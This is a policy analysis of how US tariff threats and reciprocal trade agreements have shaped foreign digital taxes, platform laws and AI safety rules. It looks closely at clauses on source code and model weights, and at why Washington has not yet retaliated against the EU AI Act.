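Canada sent about 72 percent of its goods exports to the United States in 2025, worth roughly $400 billion. If new tariffs hit half of those exports, and Canada lost 10 cents of income for every dollar of exports hit, the annual loss (L) would be 400 × 0.5 × 0.1, or $20 billion. If the chance of retaliation (p) were 50 percent, the expected loss (p × L) would be $10 billion a year. The share of exports hit, the rate of income loss and p are all assumptions. Canada's parliamentary budget office had expected the digital services tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about US$1 billion a year. On these numbers, the tax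 was worth keeping only if the chance of retaliation was below 5 percent. This conclusion is fairly robust, since halving both assumptions about the loss still leaves p × L at $2.5 billion.

Brazil sent only about 11 percent of its goods exports to the United States in 2025, worth roughly $38 billion. The same assumptions give an L of $1.9 billion and a p × L of $0.95 billion. B is harder to measure because a competition law raises little revenue, but Brazil should keep the bill if lower prices and new businesses are worth more than about 0.04 percent of its GDP. The equivalent figure for Canada is 0.4 percent.

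The table uses the same three assumptions for all five economies. The trade figures are rounded and mostly from 2025. The EU's share excludes trade between its members.

| Economy | Share of goods exports going to the US | p × L as a share of GDP | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 72% | 0.4% | Dropped its tax |
| South Korea | 17% | 0.2% | Narrowed its bill, which appears still to be pending |
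| EU | 21% | 0.07% | Kept the DMA and DSA, gave up network fees |
| India | 20% | 0.06% | Dropped both levies |
| Brazil | 11% | 0.04% | Narrowed its bill, which has passed the lower house |

### How well does the model fit?

Exposure to the American market explains part of the pattern. The most exposed country gave way fastest, and the least exposed is passing a law while already under a 25 percent tariff. But India is about as exposed as the EU and behaved quite differently, because the rules at stake differed in value. India's levies raised less than half a billion dollars a year, against a p × L of about $2 billion, and India could replace the money with other taxes. The DMA is meant to change how whole markets work, and no other policy could easily take its place.

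The United Kingdom fits the model badly. It kept its digital services tax through its May 2025 trade deal with Washington, although the tax raises only about £800 million a year and the same assumptions put p × L at about £1.5 billion. The model could still fit if British officials thought retaliation unlikely, perhaps because the United States has no large goods deficit with Britain. The model's main weakness is that one can nearly always choose values that fit the outcome afterwards, because nobody can observe p, and B is hard to measure for anything but a tax.

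Canada's and India's experience suggests that Washington may keep up the pressure after a government gives way. The formula should also account for this, by counting only how much the rule raises the chance of retaliation. If Canada faced a 50 percent chance of new tariffs with the tax and a 30 percent chance without it (both assumed), the expected cost of keeping the tax was 20 percent of $20 billion, or $4 billion a year. Dropping it was still the right choice, but by a smaller margin. The correction matters more in Brazil, where USTR had already imposed its tariff, and given six reasons for it, when the lower house voted. Deputies could reasonably doubt that rejecting the bill would get the tariff lifted, so they were risking only whatever Washington might add. A tariff already in force deters less than a threatened one unless the government imposing it can credibly promise to remove it.

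A leader who stands up to a foreign threat may also win votes at home, and this should be added to B. President Lula's poll ratings recovered somewhat after Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazil in July 2025, and Carney won the Canadian election of April 2025 by promising to resist Trump. Yet neither seems to have thought that the votes made a digital rule worth fighting for. Carney dropped the tax two months after winning. Lula's government put the bill aside two months before an election, when defiance should have won the most votes, and took it up again afterwards. Voters may reward resistance to tariffs in general without caring much about a tax on online advertising or the powers of a competition authority. The Brazilian bill received 311 votes, far more than the left-wing parties hold, which suggests that it passed because many deputies wanted the law.

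CSIS concluded early in 2026, citing Brazil and South Korea, that tariff threats lose their force when the stakes are high and voters at home support regulation. The Brazilian vote supports this conclusion, but the South Korean bill so far does not. The conclusion also rests on very few cases, and their outcomes keep changing. In August 2026, the table would probably have listed Brazil among the countries that gave way.

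Five or six cases are too few to separate the explanations. The two governments that gave way completely did so over taxes, but one of them was also by far the most dependent on American trade. The EU held out over platform laws, but it is also the only one with a market large enough to make retaliation expensive for Washington. The cases leave out bills that ministries never drafted because they expected trouble, so they probably understate how well the threats work. They may also overstate it, since governments sometimes drop a measure they no longer want and blame Washington.

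Brazil's Senate will be a better test than most of whether governments give way to US pressure. The election is over, the tariff is in place, and the bill is close enough to becoming law that a retreat would be hard to present as ordinary delay.

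## What have countries promised in trade agreements with the United States?

Since October 2025, a growing number of governments have promised the United States in writing that they will not adopt certain kinds of digital rules. This goes further than dropping a digital tax or a bill, which a government can bring back later. The promises are in Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, bilateral deals in which a country accepts US conditions in return for lower or more certain tariffs. Appleton (2026), in *Reciprocal in Name Only*, notes that the United States used to start trade negotiations with a mandate from Congress and end them with a vote there, but these agreements had neither.

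### Who has signed, and which agreements are in force?

By March 2026 nine partners had signed trade agreements with the United States: Malaysia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Taiwan, Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador and Guatemala. Jordan signed on 21 July, three days before the forced-labour duties began, and so got the 10 percent rate instead of 12.5 percent, according to International Trade Insights' *Reciprocal Trade Agreement*.

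Several other countries have only a framework, a non-binding outline of a later agreement. Thailand is the closest to signing. In November 2026 its prime minister and Trump announced that the talks were substantially concluded, but they published no tariff rates or text, according to Newsroom America's *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'* (2026). Thailand's 2025 framework included a promise on digital taxes, but Vietnam's did not, according to Bloomberg Government's *How Do US-Asia Trade Agreements Affect DSTs, FDDEI and VAT?* (2025). Switzerland and Liechtenstein made a narrower promise that covers only "harmful" digital services taxes.

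A signed agreement doesn't bind either country until both have finished their legal procedures. CSIS found early in 2026 that none of the six agreements it examined had entered into force, and at least the two largest in Southeast Asia still don't seem to have done so. In July, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would consult members of parliament before deciding on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). In February, the White House expected to complete the procedures for the Indonesian agreement within weeks, but in October Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called the agreement "proposed".

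Guatemala may be further along. Its agreement was still pending in late July, but Smith (2026) reported in *Gobierno y sector privado inician acciones para cumplir con el Acuerdo* that the government and businesses had started working to comply with it by the end of August. The status of the other agreements is less certain, and some of the smaller ones may have taken effect during the year.

### The digital clauses

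The agreements use nearly identical language on digital trade, and Malaysia's is a good example. Its text, reproduced without the annexes in the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), does not mention artificial intelligence.

**Digital taxes.** Under Article 3.1 of its agreement, Malaysia may not impose digital services taxes, or similar taxes, that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". All nine agreements signed by March have this clause. The first signatories, Malaysia and Cambodia, gave up little by accepting it, since neither had such a tax (KPMG, 2025). Malaysia made a more concrete concession by agreeing to scrap a compulsory 6 percent contribution to a domestic fund. Wong (2025) describes the contribution as a condition for operating in the country.

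**Discrimination.** Article 3.2 requires Malaysia to refrain from "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services" or against American products sold digitally. This is the clause that could apply to platform and AI rules. The tax clause includes the words "in law or in fact", but this one does not. Malaysia could argue that the negotiators left them out on purpose, so that only open discrimination counts. US lawyers could answer that "discriminate" without a qualifier also covers discrimination in fact. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) notes that the agreements leave unclear whether a discriminatory effect is enough or intent is required, and whether a legitimate purpose is a defence.

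Malaysia must also ensure that businesses can send data "across trusted borders, with appropriate protections". The agreement doesn't define a trusted border.

**Source code and technology.** Under Article 3.4, Malaysia may not make American companies hand over or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. It also may not make them buy or use a particular technology. Exceptions cover regulators' investigations, critical infrastructure, government purchasing and financial supervision. Indonesia accepted a similar clause, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including digital trade*.

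**Deals with other countries.** Malaysia and Cambodia must consult Washington before they enter into a new digital trade agreement with another country "that jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Indonesia only has to "communicate" with Washington about such agreements. Guatemala, Bangladesh and Taiwan accepted a harsher clause, which lets the United States end the whole agreement if they sign a digital deal with certain countries. For Taiwan, these are the countries on a list in US defence law, which includes China and Russia. The agreements with Argentina, Ecuador and El Salvador have no such clause.

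In November 2026 ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc that includes Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia, signed its own digital trade deal, according to Euronews' *ASEAN signs deal to ease digital trade across Southeast Asia* (2026). An agreement among neighbours on electronic payments and paperwork hardly threatens essential American interests, so it probably did not require consultation. A treaty on AI safety might not require it either, because a promise to test models or share incident reports is not obviously a "digital trade agreement".

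### Would an AI safety law break these promises?

Suppose that Malaysia passed a law on the most capable AI models, defined by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers would have to test a model for severe risks before release, report serious incidents, and give a regulator access to the model. A company that broke the law could face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Each of these duties could take a form that fits the Malaysian agreement or one that probably breaks it:

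| Duty | Form that probably fits | Form at risk | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer runs the tests and sends the regulator a summary | The developer must use a particular domestic testing system | 3.4, technology |
| Incident reports | The report describes the harm and its likely cause | The report must disclose training methods, or the data behind it may not leave Malaysia | 3.4, technology; 3.2, data |
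| Regulator access | Officials question the model as a customer would | Every developer must deposit a copy of its model | 3.4, technology |
| Fines | One scale for all companies that break the law | A yearly charge on revenue that only American developers pay | 3.1, taxes |

The law as a whole would also have to satisfy the discrimination clause, and whether it does depends on which models are compared. If 50 American models and 50 from elsewhere were on sale in Malaysia, and the law covered seven of the American ones and three of the others, an American model would be more than twice as likely to be covered, at 14 percent against 6 percent. But the law would treat any two models trained with the same computing power alike. The second comparison is fairer if computing power is a reasonable guide to danger, because the law would then regulate the models that can do the most harm. The law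 would look much worse if Malaysia had set the threshold just above its own best model without a technical reason.

A footnote to the discrimination clause gives Malaysia some help: "For greater certainty, Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest." None of the other eight agreements signed by March has this footnote. CSIS suggests the United States tightened its language in later negotiations, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Cambodia's agreement came out on the same day as Malaysia's and also lacks the footnote. Malaysia may have asked for it.

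The footnote probably protects Malaysia less than it seems to. In treaties, "for greater certainty" normally introduces a clarification of what is already true, so the footnote does not clearly excuse a discriminatory measure. For the same reason, the other countries have not necessarily lost the right to regulate by leaving it out. Malaysia could benefit most in a borderline case, such as the one about thresholds, by using the footnote to argue that a public purpose should count. The footnote is attached only to the discrimination clause, so it would not help a regulator who wants to see inside a model.

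### Can a regulator look inside the model?

The duty to give regulators access is the hardest to reconcile with the agreement. A regulator may want three kinds of access. The simplest is to question the finished model, which any customer can do and which reveals little proprietary knowledge. The second is to see the source code, the instructions for training and running the model. The third is to get a copy of the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, remove its safeguards and test what it can do without them.

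Article 3.4 lets a regulator demand source code, "or an algorithm expressed in that source code", for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, as long as there are safeguards against leaks. An inspection of one named model before its release should qualify. A standing order for all developers to file their code probably would not, because it is not tied to a specific case.

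The ban covers a model's weights, because they are a technology and arguably "proprietary knowledge". The regulator's exception, read literally, does not cover them, because it applies only to source code and algorithms written in it. On this reading, Malaysia could inspect the code that trained a dangerous model but could not insist on examining its weights. The negotiators probably didn't intend this, because they seem to have taken the exception from an older agreement about ordinary software. A regulator could avoid most of the problem by testing the model on the developer's own computers with the safeguards switched off, though the developer could object that this also gives "access to a particular technology".

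Under the exceptions, Malaysia can also ask for any access it wants when the government is the customer, and it can require access to software that critical infrastructure needs to work. It can make a developer change its source code to comply with a law if the law is consistent with the agreement.

The agreement is stricter about AI inside physical products. Malaysia must admit American goods without testing them again if they meet the applicable US or international standards (Article 2.2). A Malaysian safety test for an AI model in an imported American car or medical device could therefore break the agreement, even if Malaysia applied the same test to every manufacturer. Models used over the internet are not goods in this sense, so the article should not affect most frontier AI.

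### The older rule in the North American agreement

The Malaysian text seems to copy its source-code rule from the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020. Article 19.16 of the USMCA bars governments from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software. Its exception for regulators has almost the same wording as the one Malaysia accepted.

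The main difference is that the USMCA's ban, in Article 19.16, covers only source code and algorithms, while the Malaysian one also covers technology, production processes and other proprietary knowledge. Canada or Mexico, unlike Malaysia, could therefore argue that a demand for model weights falls outside the ban. The USMCA also has independent panels to settle disputes and general exceptions for public policy.

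The three governments were due to hold their first joint review of the USMCA on 1 July 2026. If all three confirm that they want to extend the agreement, it will run for another 16 years. Otherwise they must review it every year, and it expires in 2036 unless they agree to extend it before then. The source-code article stays in force in the meantime, though any of the three can leave the agreement with six months' notice.

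The review matters for AI mainly because it gives the United States a chance to request changes. In June, Appleton expected the new reciprocal agreements to shape American demands in North America. If Canada and Mexico accepted the wording on "proprietary knowledge" without a wider exception for regulators, they would lose their best argument for access to model weights.

### What happens if a country breaks its promise?

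The Malaysian agreement sets up no court or panel to settle disputes. If the United States thinks Malaysia has broken the agreement, Article 7.4 allows it to act under US law, after consulting Malaysia "when practicable". In practice this means Section 301, and a breach would strengthen the American case because it would leave USTR less choice about whether to retaliate. This would apply only once the agreement was in force, but USTR could still challenge a Malaysian AI law as unreasonable before then.

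Either Washington or Malaysia can also cancel their agreement with 180 days' notice. The agreements with Guatemala and Bangladesh add that the United States may restore the April 2025 tariff rates if either country signs a digital deal that Washington opposes. But those rates were imposed under an emergency law that, the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026, does not authorize tariffs, so *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* presumes that this penalty is no longer available. USTR would have to find another legal basis for the duties.

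A country that keeps its promises has much weaker protection. The Malaysian agreement does not prevent the United States from adding tariffs to counter unfair trade practices or protect national security. Malaysia understood the deal to cap its overall tariff at 19 percent. Malaysian goods have faced the 10 percent forced-labour duty since July, and in November USTR indicated a further duty of 18 to 25 percent over excess manufacturing capacity. *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (The Star, 2026) reports Johari's warning that an additional 18 percent duty could bring the total to 28 percent.

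USTR's November proposal was supposed to respect the caps in existing deals, so the total tariff may well stay at 19 percent. But Malaysia is negotiating until early 2027 to secure that rate, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). Johari has argued that Malaysia should keep the benefit of being among the first to sign.

### A precedent, or a few small markets?

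CSIS researchers think the clauses establish that a country can trade away its digital regulation for lower tariffs, and that later negotiations will start from that premise. They also think the clauses cannot stop large economies from regulating, because the six countries they studied have negligible digital markets compared with Brazil, South Korea or the EU. Guatemala, El Salvador and Argentina together accounted for less than 1 percent of US trade in 2024, according to Supply Chain Dive.

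A country's size matters less for the spread of European-style rules than for how much its own rules affect companies. OpenAI would not redesign a model for El Salvador, with or without a trade agreement. But if a dozen governments decide not to copy the AI Act, fewer regulators will have the power to investigate an incident, and the next government to propose a law will have fewer examples to cite. The signatories also include Indonesia, with more than 280 million people, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

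Some evidence suggests that the promises restrict governments on more than taxes. Indonesian associations and experts warned that their country's agreement would limit its ability to regulate platforms, data and payments to news publishers, according to The Jakarta Post's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (2026). Indonesia already had rules or plans on these subjects. The promises are vaguer on AI safety, so their main effect there may be that officials who are unsure what Washington would accept decide a new law isn't worth the risk, which can happen even before a clause enters into force.

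For AI safety, the precedent seems more important than the size of the markets, but it is weaker than CSIS suggests. The texts allow testing, incident reports and fines that apply to everyone, and only the access clause conflicts with a duty that a serious safety regulator might need to impose. Malaysia's trouble over its 19 percent ceiling also gives other governments a reason to ask for more before they sign. Thailand is in a good position to do so because USTR named it in the same investigation of excess capacity, and the joint statement on its agreement does not mention the investigation.

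## Does Washington treat AI safety rules like platform and tax rules?

Washington has criticised foreign AI rules since early 2025, but it has not aimed its tariffs, trade investigations or visa bans at them. The table lists the main US statements and measures on foreign digital rules since then, and the two large trade investigations of March 2026.

| Date | Statement or measure | Digital taxes | Platform rules | AI rules |
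|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | White House memorandum | Yes | DMA and DSA, in the fact sheet | No |
| Mar 2025 | National Trade Estimate | Yes | DMA and DSA | AI Act |
| Apr 2025 | Letter from the US Mission to the EU | No | No | Code of practice under the AI Act |
| Aug 2025 | Trump's tariff threat | Yes | In general terms | Not by name |
| Nov 2025 | Lutnick's offer on steel | No | In general terms | Not by name |
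| Dec 2025 | USTR's threat to European service companies | Yes | In general terms | No, but it named Mistral as a possible target |
| Dec 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | No | DSA | No |
| Mar 2026 | Section 301 cases on overcapacity and forced labour | No | No | No |
| Mar 2026 | National Trade Estimate | In eight jurisdictions | Competition laws in nine jurisdictions | AI Act, and AI policies in five other jurisdictions |
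| Jun 2026 | Threat of a 100 percent tariff | Yes | No | No |
| Jul 2026 | Tariff on Brazil | No | Rules on online speech | Not among the six grounds |
| Jul 2026 | Announcement of an EU investigation | No | Fines, above all Google's under the DMA | No |
| Oct 2026 | Message to EU governments on steel | No | DMA | No |
| Nov 2026 | Trump's speech at the APEC summit | No | No | AI regulation in general |

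AI rules come up explicitly in two annual lists of trade barriers, a diplomatic letter and a speech. None of the four imposed a penalty or started a legal procedure that could lead to one.

The absence of AI rules from the March 2026 investigations is weak evidence that Washington treats them differently from platform and tax rules. USTR opened the investigations to replace the tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026), and chose subjects that fit many countries at once. It also left out digital taxes.

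Greer's plans for further cases are better evidence of how Washington treats AI safety rules. At a House hearing in April, he said he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU, The Korea Times (2026) reported. He had already mentioned digital services taxes, drug prices and access to rice markets as possible subjects of new investigations, but not AI laws, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative* (2026).

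### The AI Act in the trade barrier reports

The National Trade Estimate lists foreign trade barriers, and USTR must send it to the president and Congress by 31 March each year. USTR compiles it from public comments and with help from other agencies and embassies. A listing has no legal effect, but when Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April 2025, he held up the 2025 edition and told his administration to confront the barriers in it, according to USTR's *2026 Trade Policy Agenda and 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

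*Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025), by NetChoice, an American trade association for online businesses, compares that edition with the 2024 one and finds two major additions for the EU, the DMA and the AI Act. The report treated the AI Act as a new compliance burden.

The complaint predates Trump's second term, though. In 2024 CCIA, another technology trade association, complained that the Biden administration had played down barriers identified in earlier reports, including the DMA and the AI Act. Biden's officials had also raised concerns with the EU while it was drafting the AI Act. The *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an informal diplomatic document from the U.S. government, praised the EU's "thoughtful architecture" and presented its comments as part of a growing cooperation on AI. The main change in 2025 was that the U.S. backed its objections with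 the threat of tariffs.

USTR (2026) published the next edition on 31 March 2026. St. Louis (2026) reports in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* that it lists the AI Act again, along with AI policies in five other jurisdictions. St. Louis, who directs trade work at Public Citizen, opposes the listings and has no reason to play them down. She finds that most of the new AI complaints are about efforts to build local AI industries, such as Japan's subsidies for domestic AI and public purchasing rules in South Korea and Ecuador. These are ordinary trade complaints about who gets to sell, and a government could satisfy them without changing a safety rule.

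AI regulation also seems to matter less to the industry than other digital rules. When CCIA (2026) welcomed the new edition, it listed digital services taxes, platform regulation, data localisation, limits on cloud services, content quotas and payments to news publishers, but not AI laws.

### South Korea's AI law

South Korea is a useful test because it has its own AI law. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, ten weeks before the new trade barrier report. It combines support for the industry with safety and transparency duties, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and manage the models' risks. Large foreign developers without an office in the country must also appoint a local representative. This requirement explicitly treats foreign and domestic companies differently, which the EU's AI thresholds do not.

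USTR's chapter on South Korea grew by three pages to ten and gained a section on AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). The new section is about public purchasing. In it, USTR complains that the South Korean government shuts American companies out of contracts for AI infrastructure, and cites restrictions that the science ministry placed on bids for high-performance chips in May 2025. The Korea Economic Institute's *Q1 2026 U.S.-Korea Trade, Investment, and Diplomacy Ledger* (2026) also identifies AI purchasing as a new issue, along with quotas for rice and soybeans. Neither summary mentions the AI Basic Act among the new complaints.

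The US Commerce Department treats South Korea's AI Basic Act as a normal part of doing business. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a note for American exporters, advises companies to check that they comply before they launch a product. The US has reacted quite differently to South Korea's platform bill, even though it has not become law. One likely reason is that the AI Basic Act's penalties are small. Its fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

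### Speeches and plans against AI regulation

The best evidence that AI rules are a target comes from outside the trade documents. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" and said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The United States and the United Kingdom then refused to sign the summit's final statement, which more than 60 others supported. The Center for European Policy Analysis reports that their objections differed somewhat, with one being that the text would hold back innovation and another that it was too weak on security.

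Vance's threat was broad enough to cover AI laws, but the European laws he criticised by name were the DSA and the EU's data protection law. Ten days later, the White House memorandum set out what the administration would punish and did not include AI.

In April 2025 the US government did target AI safety rules directly. The US Mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission arguing against adopting the code of practice for general-purpose AI in its existing form, according to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025). Several European governments also received the letter. The code is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties on transparency, copyright and severe risks. This is the clearest case so far of American pressure on rules for frontier developers, because the code mattered to hardly anyone else. The letter was also ordinary diplomacy of the kind governments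 routinely use when they dislike a foreign draft.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 takes a similar position. It criticises international bodies for promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and tells American diplomats to argue for lighter rules. It also aims to make allies dependent on American AI by selling them complete packages of chips, models and software. Its most concrete penalty is for American states, which could lose federal AI funding if their AI laws are too restrictive. It proposes no tariffs on countries that regulate AI. The plan is more supportive of work on severe risks than Vance's speech, since it directs a government centre to test frontier models for dangers to national security and calls for research on controlling AI systems.

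At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told the leaders of other Pacific economies, "We oppose any form of robust regulation," and added that "we won't allow that to happen", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He also called AI "almost completely good" but said that governments had to manage its "bad elements" very carefully.

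Taken literally, this is a threat against any strict AI law anywhere, and South Korea's president would have had reason to think it was aimed at him. But Trump named no law, country or penalty, whereas his threats over digital taxes usually include a tariff rate.

On 2 August 2026, three and a half months before the speech, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Washington's trade demands in the following months gave no obvious sign that it saw that date as a turning point. In mid-August it accused Brussels of helping China to evade tariffs, Euronews reported. Its October message about the DMA covered tariffs on steel and "a range of other goods", according to the POLITICO report that Penfrat quoted. The message was private, but the Commission passed it on to EU governments.

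### The administration's own safety measures

By then the administration had adopted some frontier safety measures of its own. On 29 September 2026 Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

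The EU's code of practice includes some of the same requirements. Developers who sign it promise to make someone inside the company responsible for severe risks and, in many cases, to let outside evaluators test their models. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, argues that the two sides are gradually moving closer on AI governance and child safety while the politics around them get worse. He thinks distrust now prevents them from admitting this convergence in public. In his account, the low point was Trump's attempt to take over Greenland in early 2026, which was unrelated to technology.

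Foreign regulators that require outside audits of AI companies have a decent argument against US trade penalties, because the president has asked the same companies to accept such audits. Section 301 would still allow USTR to punish a country for requiring them, though doing so would look odd.

American officials could also use the accord against foreign rules, by arguing that the companies already answer to Washington and that a second set of auditors in Brussels or Seoul would add cost but no safety. The accord is voluntary, however, and Trump's speech makes most sense if he accepts safety practices that companies agree to with him but rejects duties that a regulator can enforce with fines. On that reading, he would object to the AI Act even if its requirements matched the accord's commitments.

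### The industry's case against the AI Act

Business groups have asked the government to treat the AI Act as a trade barrier. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) named the AI Act alongside the DMA in a submission to USTR, and said that each of the EU laws it named costs, or will cost, major American companies more than $100 million a year. The Consumer Technology Association told USTR in October 2025 that it wanted to work on measures concerning AI. The US Chamber of Commerce testified at a House subcommittee hearing on the AI Act in May 2025 (Heather 2025, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*).

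The fullest version of the argument comes from ITIF. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, makes three main points:

- American companies supply most of the AI that Europeans use, including more than 95 percent of chatbot traffic, so they bear most of the cost of complying.
- The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Of the 12 developers that have probably crossed that line, seven are American and one is European.
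- Fines depend on a company's worldwide turnover, including business that has nothing to do with AI.

Her example for the last point is Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and expected about $13 billion a year from AI. She puts the maximum fine at 7 percent of turnover, which would be $19.7 billion for Microsoft, more than its expected annual AI revenue. But that ceiling is for banned uses of AI, such as social scoring. The ceiling for breaches of the general-purpose rules is 3 percent, or about $8.5 billion. Her point still holds, because this is roughly two thirds of Microsoft's expected annual AI revenue.

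The figures on developers give her argument less support. Seven of the 12 developers, or 58 percent, are American, whereas the American share of the DMA's gatekeepers is 71 percent by ITIF's count, or 86 percent if Booking is counted as American. Of the American, Chinese and European models that Nagrath counts for 2024, 70 percent were American. Comparing developers with models is rough, but it does not suggest that the EU chose its computing threshold to target Americans.

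Her stronger argument is about market share. Chinese developers have the same duties if they sell in Europe, but they sell so little there that the law hardly costs them anything, and they can spend the money they save on competing elsewhere. This is a real disadvantage for American companies, but it results from their success in Europe. The same argument would apply equally to a European chatbot law that nobody would call discriminatory, such as one on fraud.

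As a remedy, she wants Europe to simplify its rules and work more closely with Washington. Three months earlier, in ITIF's report on the DMA, Coniglio and Ezell (2026) had argued that the United States has a strong case for a Section 301 investigation, though only as a last resort. Even ITIF, one of the most determined critics of European tech regulation, asks for talks over the AI Act rather than the kind of retaliation it outlined for the DMA.

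### Why has Washington spared AI rules so far?

Four factors could plausibly explain the difference: the money foreign governments collect, discrimination against American companies, corporate lobbying, and AI laws being too new to have hurt anyone. These explanations overlap, but they imply different US responses when the Commission first penalises an American developer under the AI Act.

Some of Trump's sharpest threats came right after moves to take money from American companies. Fines on Google set off two of them, in September 2025 and July 2026, and digital taxes set off those of June 2026, one of which was aimed at French champagne and wine. In July 2026 he said that the United States was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe, as Superville and Binkley reported. Greer also complained that the EU's fines on Google came to more than 2 percent of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute,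 according to Feng Difan (冯迪凡, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. His figure is right for the two most recent fines, which total €3.84 billion against a yearly budget of about €190 billion.

AI safety rules have not yet produced a payment like that. If Washington cares mainly about money, its reaction to the first penalty will depend on the size. Google's July fine was about 0.25% of its parent company's annual turnover. At the same rate, Microsoft would pay about $700 million, within the range that has drawn tariff threats before. A pure AI developer with $20 billion of turnover would pay $50 million, and Washington might respond only with a protest.

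The visa bans don't fit this explanation, because the five Europeans had not taken money from anyone. At least on content rules, the administration is also motivated by its view of free speech. It could extend that view to AI if a regulator told a developer what its chatbot may say. A duty to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon is much harder to describe as censorship.

Washington's own explanation is **discrimination**, which also fits Section 301 best. After Trump's July announcement, ITIF again complained of "reverse-engineered gatekeeper thresholds" that overwhelmingly capture American companies. The AI Act's threshold captures a more mixed group, so on this view Washington has less reason to object. The first penalty would cause trouble if the Commission penalised an American developer but left Mistral or a Chinese company alone for the same conduct. If the Commission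 had already penalised Mistral or a Chinese company, Washington should stay fairly calm even about a large fine on an American developer.

There are two reasons to doubt that Washington cares mainly about discrimination against American companies. First, Europe also fines other foreign companies, but this has done little to quiet American complaints about European fines. They continued as before after the Irish data protection authority fined China's TikTok €530 million in May 2025. Second, South Korea's AI law explicitly treats foreign developers differently, and its requirement that they appoint a representative would be an easy target if discrimination were Washington's main concern.

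Companies have had years to lobby against the DMA and have a lot to gain from its repeal. Google told the Associated Press in July that it appreciated the administration's "engagement". A few days earlier, members of Congress had written to Trump about the DMA and the DSA, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. The companies disagree about AI rules. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice, while Meta refused. It would be awkward for the signatories to ask for tariffs against a code they have publicly accepted.

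If lobbying decides how Washington responds to a fine, the response will depend more on which company is fined than on the amount. Washington would react strongly to a fine on Google or Meta. It would probably do the same for Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, since it has already backed Musk in court over the fine on X. Anthropic could expect less help, because it fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 over military uses of its models.

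The simplest explanation is timing, since the AI Act has not yet led to any fines. The Commission could not fine a developer of general-purpose models before August 2026, and cases take a long time. If this is right, Washington has no special tolerance for AI rules and will treat the first AI fine as it treated the first fines under the DMA and the DSA.

Washington doesn't always wait for a fine, however. USTR opened its case against the French digital tax before France had collected anything, and American lawmakers attacked Brazil's bill long before the lower house voted on it. Washington also objected early to the EU's code of practice, but it did so in a letter. Timing can explain why Washington hasn't retaliated over an AI fine, but it doesn't explain as well why Washington hasn't publicly threatened a tariff to prevent one.

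| Explanation | Expected reaction to the first AI Act penalty | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Grows with the fine; a small one draws a protest | A tariff threat over a small fine, or over an order with no fine |
| Discrimination | Strong if only Americans pay, mild if others have paid too | A tariff threat after similar fines on Mistral or a Chinese developer |
| Lobbying | Strong for companies close to the White House, weak for others | Equal support for a company the administration dislikes |
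| Timing | Much like the reaction to a DMA or DSA fine | Silence after a large fine |

Money and timing together fit the record best. They explain when the main threats came, why Washington quietly accepted South Korea's law, with its tiny fines, and why ITIF's two papers differ in tone. Discrimination describes the legal form of the complaint better than its cause. Lobbying probably determines which laws USTR lists, but the AI Act has been listed twice without further consequences.

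A large AI Act fine on Google would probably draw a tariff threat within days, whatever the safety reasons for it. ITIF expects any retaliation over the DMA to be selective, such as a tax on European companies or tariffs on luxury goods, and Washington could use the same measures over AI. An order to restrict a dangerous model without a fine, which the AI Act allows, would be a better test of whether Washington objects to AI safety rules as such, because the developer would lose sales but pay Europe nothing.

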